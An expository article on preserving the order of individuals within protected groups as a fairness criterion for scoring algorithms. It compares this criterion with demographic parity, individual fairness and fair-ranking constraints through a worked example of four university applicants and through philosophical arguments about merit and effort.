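# Preserving the order of individuals within protected groups as a fairness criterion

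## What does it mean to preserve order within a group?

Order preservation within protected groups is a fairness criterion for algorithms that score people, for instance to decide who gets a loan or a university place. These algorithms learn from past records, which often reflect discrimination. Computer scientists have therefore developed corrections that bring the predictions for different groups, such as men and women, closer together. These corrections change individuals' scores, and order preservation requires that people within each group stay in the same order when ranked by score. *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity* (Rosenblatt and Witter, 2022) formally defines the criterion under the name "preserving group ordering".

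An example with four university applicants shows the problem. Alan and Boris are men, Clara and Dina are women, and a model scores each of them from 0 to 100. The men average 80 and the women 50. The university suspects that the records behind the model are biased against women, and it wants the two groups to have the same scores. Here are two ways to do this.

| Applicant | Original score | Order kept | Women swapped |
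|---|---|---|---|
| Alan | 90 | 75 | 75 |
| Boris | 70 | 55 | 55 |
| Clara | 60 | 75 | 55 |
| Dina | 40 | 55 | 75 |

Under either correction, one man and one woman have 75, and one man and one woman have 55, so a comparison of the groups alone shows no difference between the two columns. The difference matters to Clara, who led Dina by 20 points before the correction and trails her by 20 after the swap, although the university only wanted to close a gap between women and men. If the cut-off for admission is 65, she loses her place because of the swap. *Within-group fairness* (Kim, Yu and Kim, 2023) starts from the same kind of case, in which two women apply to a college, one above the line and one below, and trade places once the developers add a constraint that evens out the results for men and women.

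### Scores, labels and quantiles

A protected group is a set of people who share the same value of an attribute, such as race or sex, where unequal treatment based on that attribute is restricted. Some researchers, including Goethals, Favier and Calders (2024) in *Reranking individuals*, use the term only for the disadvantaged group. Order preservation requires the broader definition because it applies within both groups, protecting Alan's lead over Boris as much as Clara's lead over Dina.

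A score is the number a model gives a person, which can be used to rank people. A label is the recorded outcome that the model learns to predict, such as a later grade or a loan default. Labels can be biased too. Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, give the example of arrest records. Where the police patrol a neighbourhood more heavily, they arrest more of its residents, and someone with no arrest record may have committed a crime without being caught.

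Scores from different groups are hard to compare directly, so much of the literature uses positions within a group. A group's cumulative distribution function, written $F$, takes a score $t$ and returns the share of the group that scores at or below $t$. A member's within-group quantile is the value of $F$ at their own score. Clara's is 1, since both women score at or below 60, and Dina's is 1/2. Among the men, Alan's is 1 and Boris's is 1/2. The quantile function does the reverse, taking a share and returning a score. For the men, it returns 70 at 1/2.

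The "order kept" column comes from this calculation. Alan and Clara are both at quantile 1, so each receives the average of 90 and 60. Boris and Dina are both at quantile 1/2, so each receives the average of 70 and 40. Chzhen, Denis and colleagues (2020) derived the general rule in *Fair Regression with Wasserstein Barycenters*, using salaries as their example. Two candidates who hold the same position in their own groups should get the same salary, which is the average of what the market pays at that position in each group, weighted by group size.

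Demographic parity, one of three older fairness criteria that will come up often, requires that predictions have the same distribution in every group. For yes-or-no decisions, that means equal acceptance rates. For numerical scores, Chzhen and colleagues require that the share of people scoring at or below $t$ be the same in every group, for every $t$. Both corrections in the table satisfy demographic parity.

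Individual fairness requires that people who are similar for the task receive similar predictions. *Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011) defines this precisely by assuming a distance between any two people that is small when they are alike in ways that matter for the task. The classifier gives each person a probability for each outcome, and two people's probabilities may differ by no more than the distance between them.

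Under a stated causal model, counterfactual fairness requires that a person's prediction would have the same distribution if their protected attribute were different. To check this, Kusner and colleagues infer the person's unobserved background factors from the records, set the attribute to its other value, and recompute the prediction. Generali Lince, Gaucher and colleagues (2026) give a more recent example in *Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport*, where a student's ability and gender influence her homework and class participation. Her predicted grade is counterfactually fair if it has the same distribution as the grade predicted from the coursework she would have produced as a boy of the same ability. Rosenblatt and Witter hold that counterfactual fairness and demographic parity are basically equivalent, but Silva (2024) disputes this in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not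 Demographic Parity, and Other Observations*.

### Definition 8

The criterion itself is Definition 8 in Rosenblatt and Witter's paper. It starts from a set of unfair labels. An algorithm preserves group ordering if, inside each protected group, its predictions put people in the same relative order as those labels do. Write $r_i$ for the reference score of person $i$, meaning the possibly unfair number from before the correction, and $c_i$ for the corrected score. Then for any two people $i$ and $j$ in the same group,

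$$r_i < r_j \quad \text{if and only if} \quad c_i < c_j .$$

The condition applies only to pairs from the same group. Boris led Clara by 70 to 60 and trails her by 55 to 75 in the "order kept" column. Definition 8 allows this, since a correction that could not move women past men would correct very little. The definition also does not restrict the size of a lead, so Clara could stay ahead of Dina by 20 points or by a tenth of a point. The uncorrected scores satisfy it trivially, because their order has not changed. Order preservation therefore limits how scores are corrected, but the reason for correcting them has to come from something else, usually demographic parity.

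For any finite set of applicants, preserving order within a group is equivalent to preserving its members' within-group quantiles. If Definition 8 holds, the same people in Clara's group score at or below her before and after the correction, so her quantile does not change. Conversely, if every member of a group keeps the same quantile, no two of them can have changed places.

*Certifying and removing disparate impact* (2014) contains an earlier version of the idea, also defined by quantiles. It describes a way of altering data so that nobody can tell from it which group a person belongs to. An alteration "strongly preserves rank" if each value keeps its quantile within its group. The stated motive was that an employer or university using the altered data could still choose stronger applicants over weaker ones. The condition applies to one input at a time, such as a test result, whereas Definition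 8 applies to the final prediction.

### Strict, weak and graded versions

The "if and only if" means that the correction must preserve existing ties and create no new ones. If two people have equal reference scores, neither is below the other, so they must still be tied afterwards. Kim and colleagues use the same two-way condition for scores. Rosenblatt and Witter's informal description is slightly looser. They write that a person who does better than another under the same unfair conditions should also do better once those conditions are gone, which doesn't specify what should happen to two people who were tied.

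A weak version allows new ties and requires only that if $r_i < r_j$, then $c_i \le c_j$. This is easy to satisfy, and too easy when a model gives every applicant 50 without using any information about them. That model passes because it never reverses a pair. It also satisfies demographic parity, and Dwork and colleagues note that mapping everyone to the same outcome always satisfies their own condition, individual fairness. Only the strict version of order preservation rules the model out, at least where the reference scores differ.

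A criterion for yes-or-no decisions has to tolerate some ties, because most people in a group share an outcome with somebody else. Kim and colleagues therefore use the weak version for these decisions. They compare the corrected decisions with those of a model trained without any fairness constraint. If the correction accepts someone the original model had rejected and rejects someone in the same group the original model had accepted, those two people have switched order, which violates the criterion. A group therefore passes only if nobody moves from rejection to acceptance or nobody moves from acceptance to rejection. A relaxed form allows both kinds of change, as long as the rarer one affects less than a small chosen share of the group.

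This test can miss a change of order within a group, as the example of the four applicants shows. With a cut-off of 65, the original model accepts Alan and Boris and rejects both women. After the swap, the university accepts Alan and Dina. Boris loses his place and Dina gains one, so neither group has both someone who gains a place and someone who loses one, and the swap passes the test. Yet Dina got in ahead of Clara, who had the higher original score. Because the original model rejected both women, a test that looks only at decisions cannot detect that Clara ranked above Dina.

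*On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) defines a criterion for final decisions: within each group, everyone accepted must have a higher underlying probability of a good outcome than everyone rejected. In practice, this means each group has one cut-off, with everyone above it accepted and everyone below it rejected. Dina's acceptance violates the criterion in what the text calls the extreme form, where all the accepted members of a group have lower probabilities than all the rejected ones.

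Real corrections rarely keep every pair or reverse every pair, so researchers also want a measure of degree. The usual one is Kendall's tau, which compares two rankings pair by pair. A pair is concordant if both rankings put the same person ahead and discordant if they disagree. Goethals and colleagues give the formula as

$$\tau = \frac{\text{concordant pairs} - \text{discordant pairs}}{\text{all pairs}} ,$$

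which is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones. For the women in the example there is a single pair. The swap makes it discordant, so $\tau = (0-1)/1 = -1$. For the men $\tau$ is 1, and under the order-keeping correction it is 1 in both groups. With more people the values fill in. If a group has three members and two neighbours trade places, two pairs out of three survive and $\tau$ is $(2-1)/3$, or about 0.33.

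It matters that tau is calculated within each group. Across all four applicants, the order-keeping correction leaves three pairs concordant, makes one discordant (Boris and Clara) and creates two ties (Alan with Clara, Boris with Dina). Tau is then $(3-1)/6$, again about 0.33, even though the correction fully satisfies Definition 8. A low tau across the whole list may therefore reflect only the intended changes between groups. Goethals and colleagues accordingly report a separate value for each group next to the overall figure.

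Readers also need to check which formula a published figure uses. Kim and colleagues define Kendall's tau as the share of pairs that agree, which runs from 0 to 1, while the usual version runs from −1 to 1. Without ties, 0.9 on their scale equals 0.8 on the usual one. They set the target at 1 and then allow a small shortfall $\delta$, which makes the strictness of the criterion adjustable. Their measure counts a new tie as a failure, so a constant prediction scores 0, the same as a complete reversal. A constant prediction also scores 0 on the usual formula, but there 0 is the midpoint of the scale.

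*Fair Bubble Sort* (2026), a method for ranking people fairly with respect to attributes such as age or income, uses another count, the Kemeny distance. This is the number of pairs whose order in the new ranking differs from their order by original score. It covers the whole list, and counting only within groups would be hard for attributes like these. Hardly any two applicants have exactly the same income, so Definition 8 has almost no pairs to compare unless someone groups incomes into bands, and the result then depends on where the bands begin and end.

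### Which order counts as the reference

Every version above compares a corrected order with a reference order, but none specifies what the reference should be. Rosenblatt and Witter are not entirely consistent about this. They refer to unfair labels in Definition 8 and to the ordering from "a (possibly) unfair predictor" in the next sentence. In their law-school experiment, the corrections that preserve order by design agree with the ranking of a linear model trained without fairness constraints, so the reference order there comes from a model's scores. Kim and colleagues also use an unconstrained model as the reference.

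Labels and model scores can put the same two people in opposite orders. A label records what happened once, including luck. Generali Lince and colleagues point out that two students of equal ability can end up with different grades, partly because of bias and partly because of chance factors such as how each handles stress. A model smooths out such accidents and predicts something closer to an average. Suppose Clara and Dina had both enrolled, and Dina had earned the higher first-year grade. The swap would then break the order of the model's scores but restore the order of the labels, so the correction would fail Definition 8 with the scores as the reference and, for the women, pass it with the labels.

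Scores have practical advantages over labels. New applicants have no label, so the model's uncorrected score may be the only order available when the decision is made. Many labels are also yes-or-no records, such as whether a student passed the bar exam. Taken literally, the strict version would then force everyone in a group with the same label to tie, so the corrected score could take only two values in each group. The "if and only if" makes good sense only for a reference with finer gradations.

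An admissions office would ideally preserve the order of applicants' true qualifications, but nobody observes that order directly. *On the (im)possibility of fairness* (2016) separates a "construct space" of the qualities that matter, such as an applicant's grit, from an "observed space" of the features that stand in for them, such as her score on a grit survey. Researchers can use true quality as the reference only where they know it. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) does so when it compares ranking methods. It computes tau-b, a form of Kendall's tau that adjusts for ties, between each method's estimated scores and the true latent scores. A high value there means that a method has recovered the right order, whereas in Goethals and colleagues' comparison it means that a method has kept the original model's order, whether or not that order was right.

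A model can rank people within a group correctly even when its scores are biased. In an example from Goethals and colleagues, a person's fair probability of a high income is their years of education divided by 50, and bias in the data lowers the model's scores for women by 10%. A woman with 16 years of education should score 0.32 but gets 0.288, and a woman with 12 years should score 0.24 but gets 0.216. The woman with more education still ranks higher, as she should.

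The order within a group can depend on the choice of label, as a case from medicine shows. Some health systems pick patients for extra-care programmes with commercial risk tools, which often predict future medical spending as a stand-in for medical need. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* recounts a finding by Obermeyer and colleagues that Black patients were less likely to enter such a programme than white patients with the same level of need, because white patients have better access to care and so incur higher costs. That finding compares the two groups, but access also varies among Black patients, and a very sick patient who rarely sees a doctor can cost less than a healthier one who goes often. A correction that preserved the order of spending within each group would keep the healthier patient ahead, even though ordering by need would put the sicker patient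 first.

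## How does this differ from group parity and individual fairness?

Order preservation, demographic parity and individual fairness are logically independent: a correction can meet any two of them and fail the third. The four applicants are enough to show this, once individual fairness has a formula. In symbols, the condition that Dwork and colleagues place on every two people $x$ and $y$ is

$$D(M(x), M(y)) \le d(x, y),$$

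where $M(x)$ stands for the probabilities that the classifier gives $x$, $d$ for the distance between the two people and $D$ for the distance between their probabilities. If the only outcomes are admission and rejection, one of their choices for $D$ is simply the difference between the two chances of admission.

Suppose the university runs a lottery in which an applicant's corrected score is her percentage chance of a place. Suppose also, for now, that the distance between two applicants is the gap between their original scores. Clara's and Dina's original scores were 20 points apart, so their chances may differ by at most 20 percentage points.

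| Correction | Alan | Boris | Clara | Dina | Order preserved | Demographic parity | Individual fairness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90 | 70 | 60 | 40 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Order kept | 75 | 55 | 75 | 55 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Women swapped | 75 | 55 | 55 | 75 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Women's scores halved | 90 | 70 | 30 | 20 | Yes | No | No |
| All scores mirrored | 10 | 30 | 40 | 60 | No | No | Yes |
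| Order kept, gaps halved | 70 | 60 | 70 | 60 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The swap that made Clara lose her place satisfies group parity, and it satisfies individual fairness because no two applicants end up further apart than they began. The correction that keeps the order fails individual fairness because one pair, Boris and Clara, goes from 10 points apart to 20.

### Parity and order

Order preservation alone does not ensure group parity. Halving the women's scores keeps Clara ahead of Dina, so Definition 8 holds, but it widens the gap between the group averages from 30 points to 55.

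Parity has the opposite weakness, because it does not constrain which members of a group benefit. Dwork and colleagues describe an abuse they call the self-fulfilling prophecy, in which someone deliberately picks unqualified members of a group so that their failures can justify later discrimination. They mention a milder variant in hiring, where auditors check that a firm interviews enough minority candidates but check less carefully whether it invites the best ones. *Omnipredictors for Constrained Optimization* (Hu, Livni-Navon and colleagues, 2022) gives a lending version, in which a lender who counts it as a loss whenever a member of the protected group repays a loan will meet a group quota by lending to the likely defaulters.

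In that case the lender's objective reverses the order, and parity doesn't prevent it. Hu and colleagues call a decision rule rank-preserving if a higher predicted chance of success never leads to a worse decision within the same group, which is the weak version of order preservation. They prove that under a parity or budget constraint, some optimal rule has this property. They assume that the objective favours people who succeed, that higher predictions correspond to higher success rates, and that the rule is allowed to randomize.

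### Distance without direction

Individual fairness limits how far apart two people's scores may be, but not which of them scores higher. Mirroring, which replaces each score with 100 minus that score, keeps every gap the same but reverses the order within both groups. Räz (2023), in *Gerrymandering Individual Fairness*, proves the general result and concedes that a complete reversal would ruin the accuracy of any decent model. He therefore adds a local version, which he calls folding. Folding the range from 50 to 60 leaves scores below 50 unchanged, mirrors those between 50 and 60 around 50, and subtracts 20 from everything above 60. Four women with scores of 45, 52, 58 and 66 then get 45, 48, 42 and 46. No gap between any two of them has widened, so individual fairness still holds, but three of the six pairs have changed order, and the woman who ranked third now ranks first while the woman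 who ranked second now ranks last.

Räz measures the damage by counting the reversed pairs in each group. A fold placed where one group's scores cluster reverses more pairs in that group than in the other.

The condition proposed by Dwork and colleagues stops a university from treating two similar women very differently. When two women differ a good deal, however, it allows a large gap in how they are treated, in favor of either one. Räz points out that putting a group's weaker candidates ahead of its stronger ones produces the self-fulfilling prophecy that Dwork and colleagues say their condition rules out.

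Räz also considers giving everyone within a range the same score and shifting the other scores to close the gap. This also preserves individual fairness, and he notes that checking the order of scores would not detect it. That is true if the check looks only for reversals, but the change violates Definition 8, which forbids new ties.

Order preservation can also hold where individual fairness fails. If two women score 60 and 59 and a correction gives them 75 and 55, their order is intact, but the gap between them has grown from one point to 20. Cut-offs routinely widen small gaps in this way. Räz observes that applying a threshold to an individually fair score produces a yes-or-no rule that may not be individually fair.

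### What counts as similar

The table's conclusions about individual fairness assume that original scores measure similarity, which is questionable when the university suspects those scores are biased. Dwork and colleagues want the distance between two people to reflect how similar they truly are, or society's best approximation of that. They also discuss a rationale for affirmative action, which is that the strongest members of a disadvantaged group may resemble the strongest members of the other group more than their records suggest, so it makes sense to adjust distances between the groups but not within them.

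Suppose that bias lowered each woman's score by 30 points. Clara should then have 90, the same as Alan, and Dina 70, the same as Boris. With distances based on these adjusted scores, the order-keeping correction satisfies individual fairness, and the swap violates it because it puts Alan and Clara 20 points apart. So the conflict between order-keeping parity and individual fairness came from how the distances compared men with women. Individual fairness still ignores which person ranks higher, and no choice of distance fixes that here. Mirroring the adjusted scores gives Alan and Clara 10 and Boris and Dina 30, which satisfies both parity and individual fairness but reverses the order within both groups.

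Without such an adjustment, the conflict occurs in general. *On the (In)Compatibility between Group Fairness and Individual Fairness* (Xu and Strohmer, 2024) proves that under mild assumptions, the most accurate parity correction, the quantile averaging behind the order-keeping scores, violates any rule that limits the difference between two predictions to a fixed multiple of the distance between the two people, unless parity already held. For example, suppose a man and a woman have the same original score. Their distance is zero, so the rule requires equal corrected scores, but they usually hold different positions in their own groups, so the correction gives them different scores. The last row of the table avoids this conflict only because none of the four applicants shares a score with someone of the other sex.

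Xu and Strohmer also examine a looser rule, under which people closer than some $\epsilon$ must get predictions closer than some $\delta$. The best parity correction can satisfy this rule. With $\epsilon$ at 15 points and $\delta$ at 25, the order-keeping correction does so, because Boris and Clara, the only pair within 15 points, finish 20 apart.

Dwork and colleagues had already proposed a different compromise, which requires parity and applies the distance condition only to pairs from the same group. Their method matches each member of the disadvantaged group with a mix of people from the other group, keeping the total distance small and giving similar members similar mixes. Each member then receives the average treatment of the people in their mix. They argue partly that information about distances may be less reliable between groups than within them. This condition covers the same pairs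 as order preservation, but it still limits only the size of the gap in treatment.

### Pairs from different groups

Order preservation does not constrain how members of different groups rank against each other. Among 50 men and 50 women, 2,500 of the 4,950 pairs consist of a man and a woman, and the criterion does not prevent a qualified woman from ranking below a less qualified man. *A fairness-aware extension of Stochastic Multicriteria Acceptability Analysis for ranking* (2026) describes a criterion for such cases called pairwise fairness, which requires that a ranking not systematically place members of the disadvantaged group below less qualified members of the other group.

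Equal opportunity also compares groups, but it requires only that people who would succeed have the same chance of selection in every group. Suppose all four applicants would graduate. If the university admits Alan and Dina, half of the future graduates in each group get in and equal opportunity holds, even though Dina has overtaken Clara. If it admits Alan, Boris and Clara, nobody has overtaken a member of their own group, but equal opportunity fails because the rates are 100% for men and 50% for women.

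A score is calibrated if it matches the actual success rate, so that 60% of the people given a 60% chance succeed. A calibrated model can still rank people in the wrong order. For example, four women might have true chances of graduating of 90%, 10%, 60% and 60%. A model that gives the first two 50% and the others 60% is calibrated, because the first two women's true chances average 50%, but it ranks the most promising woman below two weaker candidates. A model that gave each woman half her true chance would rank them correctly but would not be calibrated.

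### The same idea in fair ranking

Researchers who study rankings had written down a version of order preservation five years before Rosenblatt and Witter did. An early form was Yang and Stoyanovich's procedure for generating test data, described in *Fairness in Ranking* (2021). It splits a ranked list into two, one for each group, then rebuilds a single list by repeatedly taking the top remaining person from one of them, choosing the protected group with probability $p$. If women are the protected group, the groups mix about evenly at $p = 0.5$, while every man comes before every woman at $p = 0$. The order within each group stays the same for every $p$, so the segregated list satisfies order preservation as fully as the mixed one.

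Zehlike, Hajian and colleagues (2017), in *FA\*IR*, turned this into an explicit constraint called in-group monotonicity. Write $r(i)$ for a candidate's position in a list of the top $k$, with 1 as the best, and $q_i$ for the candidate's qualification score. For any two members of the same group,

$$r(i) < r(j) \quad \text{implies} \quad q_i \ge q_j .$$

Everyone left off the list counts as position $k+1$, so the rule also forbids listing a woman while omitting a better-qualified woman. The rule is weaker than Definition 8 because it treats all omitted candidates as tied. It compares candidates by qualification score, which, as Zehlike and colleagues acknowledge, may itself be biased.

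A separate rule uses a statistical test to set the minimum number of protected candidates at each point in the list. With a target share of 50% and a significance level of 10%, the first four candidates must include at least one protected candidate, the first seven at least two and the first nine at least three, before an adjustment for repeated testing. The algorithm keeps one queue for each group, sorted by qualification. It takes the next protected candidate when the minimum requires one and otherwise takes the better of the two at the front. As a result, a candidate can rank below someone less qualified only if that person is from the other group. *hyperFA\*IR* (2025) revises the approach for finite pools of candidates and focuses on group fairness.

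Selecting by several attributes at once makes it harder to preserve the order within each group. *Balanced Ranking with Diversity Constraints* (Yang, Gkatzelis and Stoyanovich, 2019) defines in-group fairness as requiring that the people selected from a group be its highest scorers. In its example, 12 candidates compete for four committee seats.

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| White | 99, 98 | 96, 95 |
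| Black | 91, 91 | 90, 89 |
| Asian | 87, 87 | 86, 83 |

The committee needs two men, two women and at least one member of each race. In-group fairness for both sexes is then impossible, because the two best men and the two best women are all white. The committee with the highest total score (373) has members scoring 99, 98, 90 and 86. It includes the two best men but neither of the two best women.

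Yang and colleagues measure such failures in two ways. Their ratio divides a group's lowest accepted score by its highest rejected score, which for the women is 86/96, or about 0.90. For each accepted member of a group, their aggregated measure takes everyone in the group who scored at least as high and calculates the accepted people's share of the combined score. The lowest share is the group's value. The women do much worse on this measure, at 90/281, or about 0.32. Replacing the members who scored 98 and 90 with the top white woman and a Black man lowers the committee's total score by one point and raises the women's aggregated value to 0.40, but the men's ratio, which had been perfect, falls to 0.93. Yang and colleagues choose between such outcomes by making the worst-treated group's value as high as possible, then the next worst, and so on.

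Whether a selection preserves order within groups also depends on how the groups are defined. If each combination of race and sex is its own group, the first committee preserves order because it includes both white men, the better Black woman and the better Asian woman.

### Measures that register order, and measures that miss it

Most measures of group fairness in rankings do not respond to order within groups. In *Properties of Group Fairness Metrics for Rankings*, Schumacher, Sikdar and colleagues (2023) tested 11 of them for a property called intra-group fairness and found that only two have it. A measure has this property if it rises when two members of the protected group who are in the wrong order by relevance (how well they suit the search) are put in the right order, and falls when the same correction is made for two members of the other group.

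One of them, disparate impact difference, weights each person's relevance by the attention their position attracts, averages the result within each group and divides it by the group's average relevance. It then subtracts the other group's figure from the protected group's, and zero counts as fair. A good value on such a measure does not mean that the people within each group are in the right order. With the four applicants' original scores as relevance, the ranking Alan, Clara, Boris, Dina gets about −0.23. Putting Boris ahead of Alan, who is better qualified, moves the figure closer to zero, to about −0.17.

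Newer studies often report how well order within groups is preserved. *Fairness-aware PageRank via Edge Reweighting* (2025) compares ways of making PageRank, which scores items in a network by their links, fairer between groups. It calculates Spearman's correlation (another measure of agreement between rankings, from −1 to 1) between each group's old and new scores, then averages the results, weighted by group size. This average can hide a small group's loss of order. If one group has 90% of the items and keeps its order, while another has the other 10% and is completely reversed, the result is still 0.8. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* counts the pairs misordered relative to true skill for each group, giving larger errors more weight. The count includes every pair with at least one member from the group, so a high figure may come from errors within the group,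 between groups, or both.

### Rankings that answer to evidence

All these criteria take scores as given. *Learning from Outcomes* (Dwork, Kim et al., 2019) instead starts from records of who succeeded and who did not. Such records cannot reveal one person's chance of success, so the paper compares the average outcomes of sets of people. One set dominates another of equal size if each of its members can be paired with a lower-ranked member of the other set. A ranking is domination-compatible if, for every pair of sets in a collection fixed in advance, a dominating set never has a clearly worse average outcome than the set it dominates. The collection may include overlapping sets, such as women and women with high grades.

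A stronger requirement, evidence-consistency, is that some scoring function must fit the ranking and get the average outcome of every set in a chosen collection approximately right. Dwork, Kim and colleagues show that even this can allow unfair rankings. Suppose everyone in one set has an 80% chance of success and everyone else has a 50% chance. A scoring function gives everyone in the first set 0.8 and gives each of the others 0 or 1 by coin toss. Its averages are about right for every large set chosen beforehand, yet roughly half of the weaker candidates rank above the whole stronger set. The remedy is to add to the collection the sets that the ranking creates, such as everyone at the same level, and their overlaps with the original sets. The people scored 1 then form a set of their own, and their 50% success rate shows that their scores are wrong. A score that is calibrated within every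 set of the original collection produces a ranking that meets this stricter requirement.

For Clara and Dina, the protection is weaker than order preservation in that a ranking may put Dina first if no set in the collection separates the two women. It is also stronger in some cases. If women with high grades succeed more often than women with low grades, a ranking that puts all the women with low grades above those with high grades violates it, even if the ranking preserves the order of an earlier model's scores.

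## Why require it?

A university can equalise the scores of men and women without preserving the order of candidates within each group, so preserving that order needs its own justification. The four main arguments for it are that people are owed a reason when someone overtakes them, that whoever did better under unfair conditions has earned the better score, that rank among people in similar circumstances shows effort, and that careless corrections can hurt a disadvantaged group's best candidates.

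### A reason for being overtaken

Suppose Clara asks why Dina now ranks above her. The university can answer that it wanted to equalise men and women, but that only explains why Clara moved relative to Alan and Boris. The university could have closed the same gap and kept the two women in their original order. Something else put Dina ahead, and if nobody can say what, it may have been a mistake.

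Rosenblatt and Witter found it surprising that two algorithms could be fair under the same definitions and still make radically different predictions about individuals. They warn that inexplicable decisions in a supposedly fair process can hide unforeseen technical bias. They argue that preserving the order of individuals within each protected group should therefore make an algorithm more transparent and trustworthy, but they did not test whether it increases trust.

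Group measures miss Clara's complaint because they compare protected groups, and the person who overtook her is another woman. Fazelpour and Lipton (2020), in *Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective*, object that fairness metrics treat protected groups as the only comparisons that matter. An employee whose boss marks him down for his height has a legitimate grievance even if height is not a protected attribute. Order preservation covers Clara's case, but it still only compares people with one another. Fazelpour and Lipton point out that some injustices need no comparison, as when a judge denies parole to every defendant regardless of the facts. Order preservation can miss such injustices, since a judge who doubled every sentence would wrong all the defendants without changing their order.

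One objection is that keeping an order doesn't explain it. If nobody understands why the original model put Clara first, an order-preserving correction won't make the reason clearer. A change of order can also have a good explanation. The university might have learned that Dina's school marks more harshly than Clara's, which would explain to Clara why Dina now ranks above her, even though the correction violates Definition 8.

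The argument survives this objection as a weaker rule that a university should not reorder people unless it can explain why. According to *"Patriarchy Hurts Men Too." Does Your Model Agree?* (2024), Goethals and colleagues take roughly this position. They treat reordering within a group as a sign that a model is not behaving as expected, and accept it only when bias also affects people differently within the group.

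### Merit under the same conditions

Rosenblatt and Witter appeal to merit when they suggest that whoever did better under the same unfair conditions should also do better without them. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* contains a similar intuition about lending, where it would seem unfair to refuse one applicant and lend to another from the same group who is less likely to repay.

The merit argument holds only if the scores measure something relevant, both people faced the same conditions, and removing those conditions would not reverse their order. The second assumption is easy to overlook. Clara and Dina are both women, but they may have had different schools, incomes and teachers. If unfair conditions lowered Clara's score by 5 points and Dina's by 30, Dina would be ahead without them, 70 to 65.

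This can happen with the SAT, an American university admissions test. *Fairness in Ranking* quotes an argument by Khan and colleagues that SAT scores exaggerate the potential of students who can afford a lot of test preparation and understate the potential of students who cannot. Since income varies among women, and among Black applicants, the test can put members of either group in the wrong order.

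People who face identical conditions won't necessarily keep the same order once those conditions are removed. In *Effort as Responsibility*, Jenkins imagines a student at a deprived school who excels because she is desperate to escape. She would not have shown the same drive in easier circumstances. If the school improved, classmates who needed better teaching more than she did might overtake her.

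A defender of the merit argument can reply by using smaller groups, whose members have more in common. Rosenblatt and Witter partly do this in their law-school experiment, which groups students by the combination of race and sex. A defender can also say that the university should keep the original order because it doesn't know who suffered more. That is a sensible default, but it relies on the university's ignorance and does little to show what either woman deserves.

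### Rank as a measure of effort

The economist John Roemer's theory of equal opportunity gives moral meaning to rank within a group. In *Equality of opportunity*, Roemer (2002) holds people responsible for their effort but not for their circumstances, such as their parents' income. He calls a group of people who share the same circumstances a type.

Comparing effort between types is difficult because circumstances also influence how hard people try. Roemer therefore compares each person only with others of the same type. In his example, effort is spread evenly from 1 to 2 in an advantaged type and from 0.25 to 1.25 in a disadvantaged type. An effort of 1.25 is the highest in the disadvantaged type but exceeds only a quarter of the advantaged type. Roemer concludes that a disadvantaged person at 1.25 tried very hard and an advantaged person at 1.25 did not. By this measure, the disadvantaged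 person tried as hard as an advantaged person at 2.

Researchers can rarely observe effort, so Roemer assumes that it accounts for every difference in outcome that remains within a type when all its members face the same policy. He also assumes that more effort brings a better outcome. Someone at the 60th percentile of their type's incomes is then at the 60th percentile of its effort too. Write $v^t(p,\varphi)$ for the outcome of people in type $t$ at quantile $p$ under policy $\varphi$. His preferred policy maximises

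$$\int_0^1 \min_t v^t(p,\varphi)\,dp .$$

This measure takes the outcome of the worst-off type at each quantile and adds these outcomes across all quantiles. It favours equal outcomes for people of the same rank in different types, but does not require equal outcomes for people of different ranks within a type. Roemer (2009), in *How to Equalize Opportunities*, explains that this inequality remains because people who make more effort should do better.

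The order-keeping correction follows the same pattern when it gives Alan and Clara equal scores and keeps Clara ahead of Dina. *Fairness in Ranking* connects this to algorithms by suggesting that a ranker in Roemer's tradition could rank each group separately and take the top people from each list. If rank measures effort, the swap puts Dina ahead of Clara even though Clara tried harder.

Roemer's own policies usually intervene much earlier, though. One of his studies, which Jenkins summarises, is about equalising the earning power of young American men through school spending. The recommended spending is $5,360 per pupil for those whose better-educated parent had less than eight years of schooling, and $1,110 for those with a parent who had some higher education. Spending like this could change who works hardest. Roemer's formula does not require the same individuals to keep their ranks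 from one policy to another, so using his theory to defend the order of existing scores requires a further argument.

Critics deny that rank reflects effort. Jenkins describes two steelworkers of the same type. One likes company, spends his evenings among heavy smokers and limits himself to a couple of cigarettes. The other prefers to go home alone and is never tempted. The loner smokes less and so seems to have tried harder, although only the sociable man had to exercise restraint. Luck causes similar errors, as when a child becomes fascinated by science after happening to see the astronomer Carl Sagan on television. Jenkins argues that types narrow enough to account for such events would contain one person each, which would leave no order to preserve.

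Jenkins also reports an objection by the philosopher Mathias Risse, who notes that a person's rank depends on how hard everyone else in the type tries, which the person cannot control. Roemer replied that people control their own effort, so they can move up or down within their type. Jenkins accepts this reply but doubts that people have as much control as it assumes.

Roemer concedes to such critics in his 2002 paper that the method does not distinguish luck from effort. In *Epistemological Issues in the Theory of Equality of Opportunity* (2024), he adds that when types are broad, the method wrongly attributes the influence of unmeasured circumstances to effort. His example combines family income, sex, race, rural or urban background and IQ into 128 types. Narrower types reduce this error but leave fewer pairs of people whose order must be preserved. If all 128 types were the same size,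 fewer than 1% of pairs would share a type, compared with about half if people were divided only into equal numbers of men and women.

The 2024 paper also treats everything a child does before an age of moral consent, perhaps 16, as a circumstance. On that view, much of an 18-year-old's school record is not evidence of effort for which the student is responsible, and neither is a rank that a university calculates from it.

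Roemer's broader defence is that philosophers hold his theory to an ideal standard when policymakers only need to be approximately right. This defence is more convincing for school budgets than for rankings of applicants. A budget covers thousands of pupils, so errors about individuals may partly cancel out. But if two women are competing for one place, misjudging their effort can mean the wrong one gets it.

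### Protecting a group's strongest members

A further argument is that a university can correct the number of women it admits and still pass over the best of them. Yang and colleagues explain why this happens when quotas cover several attributes at once. A candidate who belongs to two underrepresented groups fills two quotas with one place, which frees another place for a high scorer from outside those groups. A selection algorithm may therefore choose her even if she is not among the top candidates in either of her groups.

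Yang and colleagues observed this in data on 5,110 people from an American medical survey. They ranked people by their number of medical visits and selected between 20 and 100 of them, with quotas for eight racial groups and two age groups. In some groups, the lowest-ranked person selected had made less than a tenth as many visits as someone in the same group who was left out. The order within groups was least well preserved among American Indians and younger people, two groups with relatively low scores.

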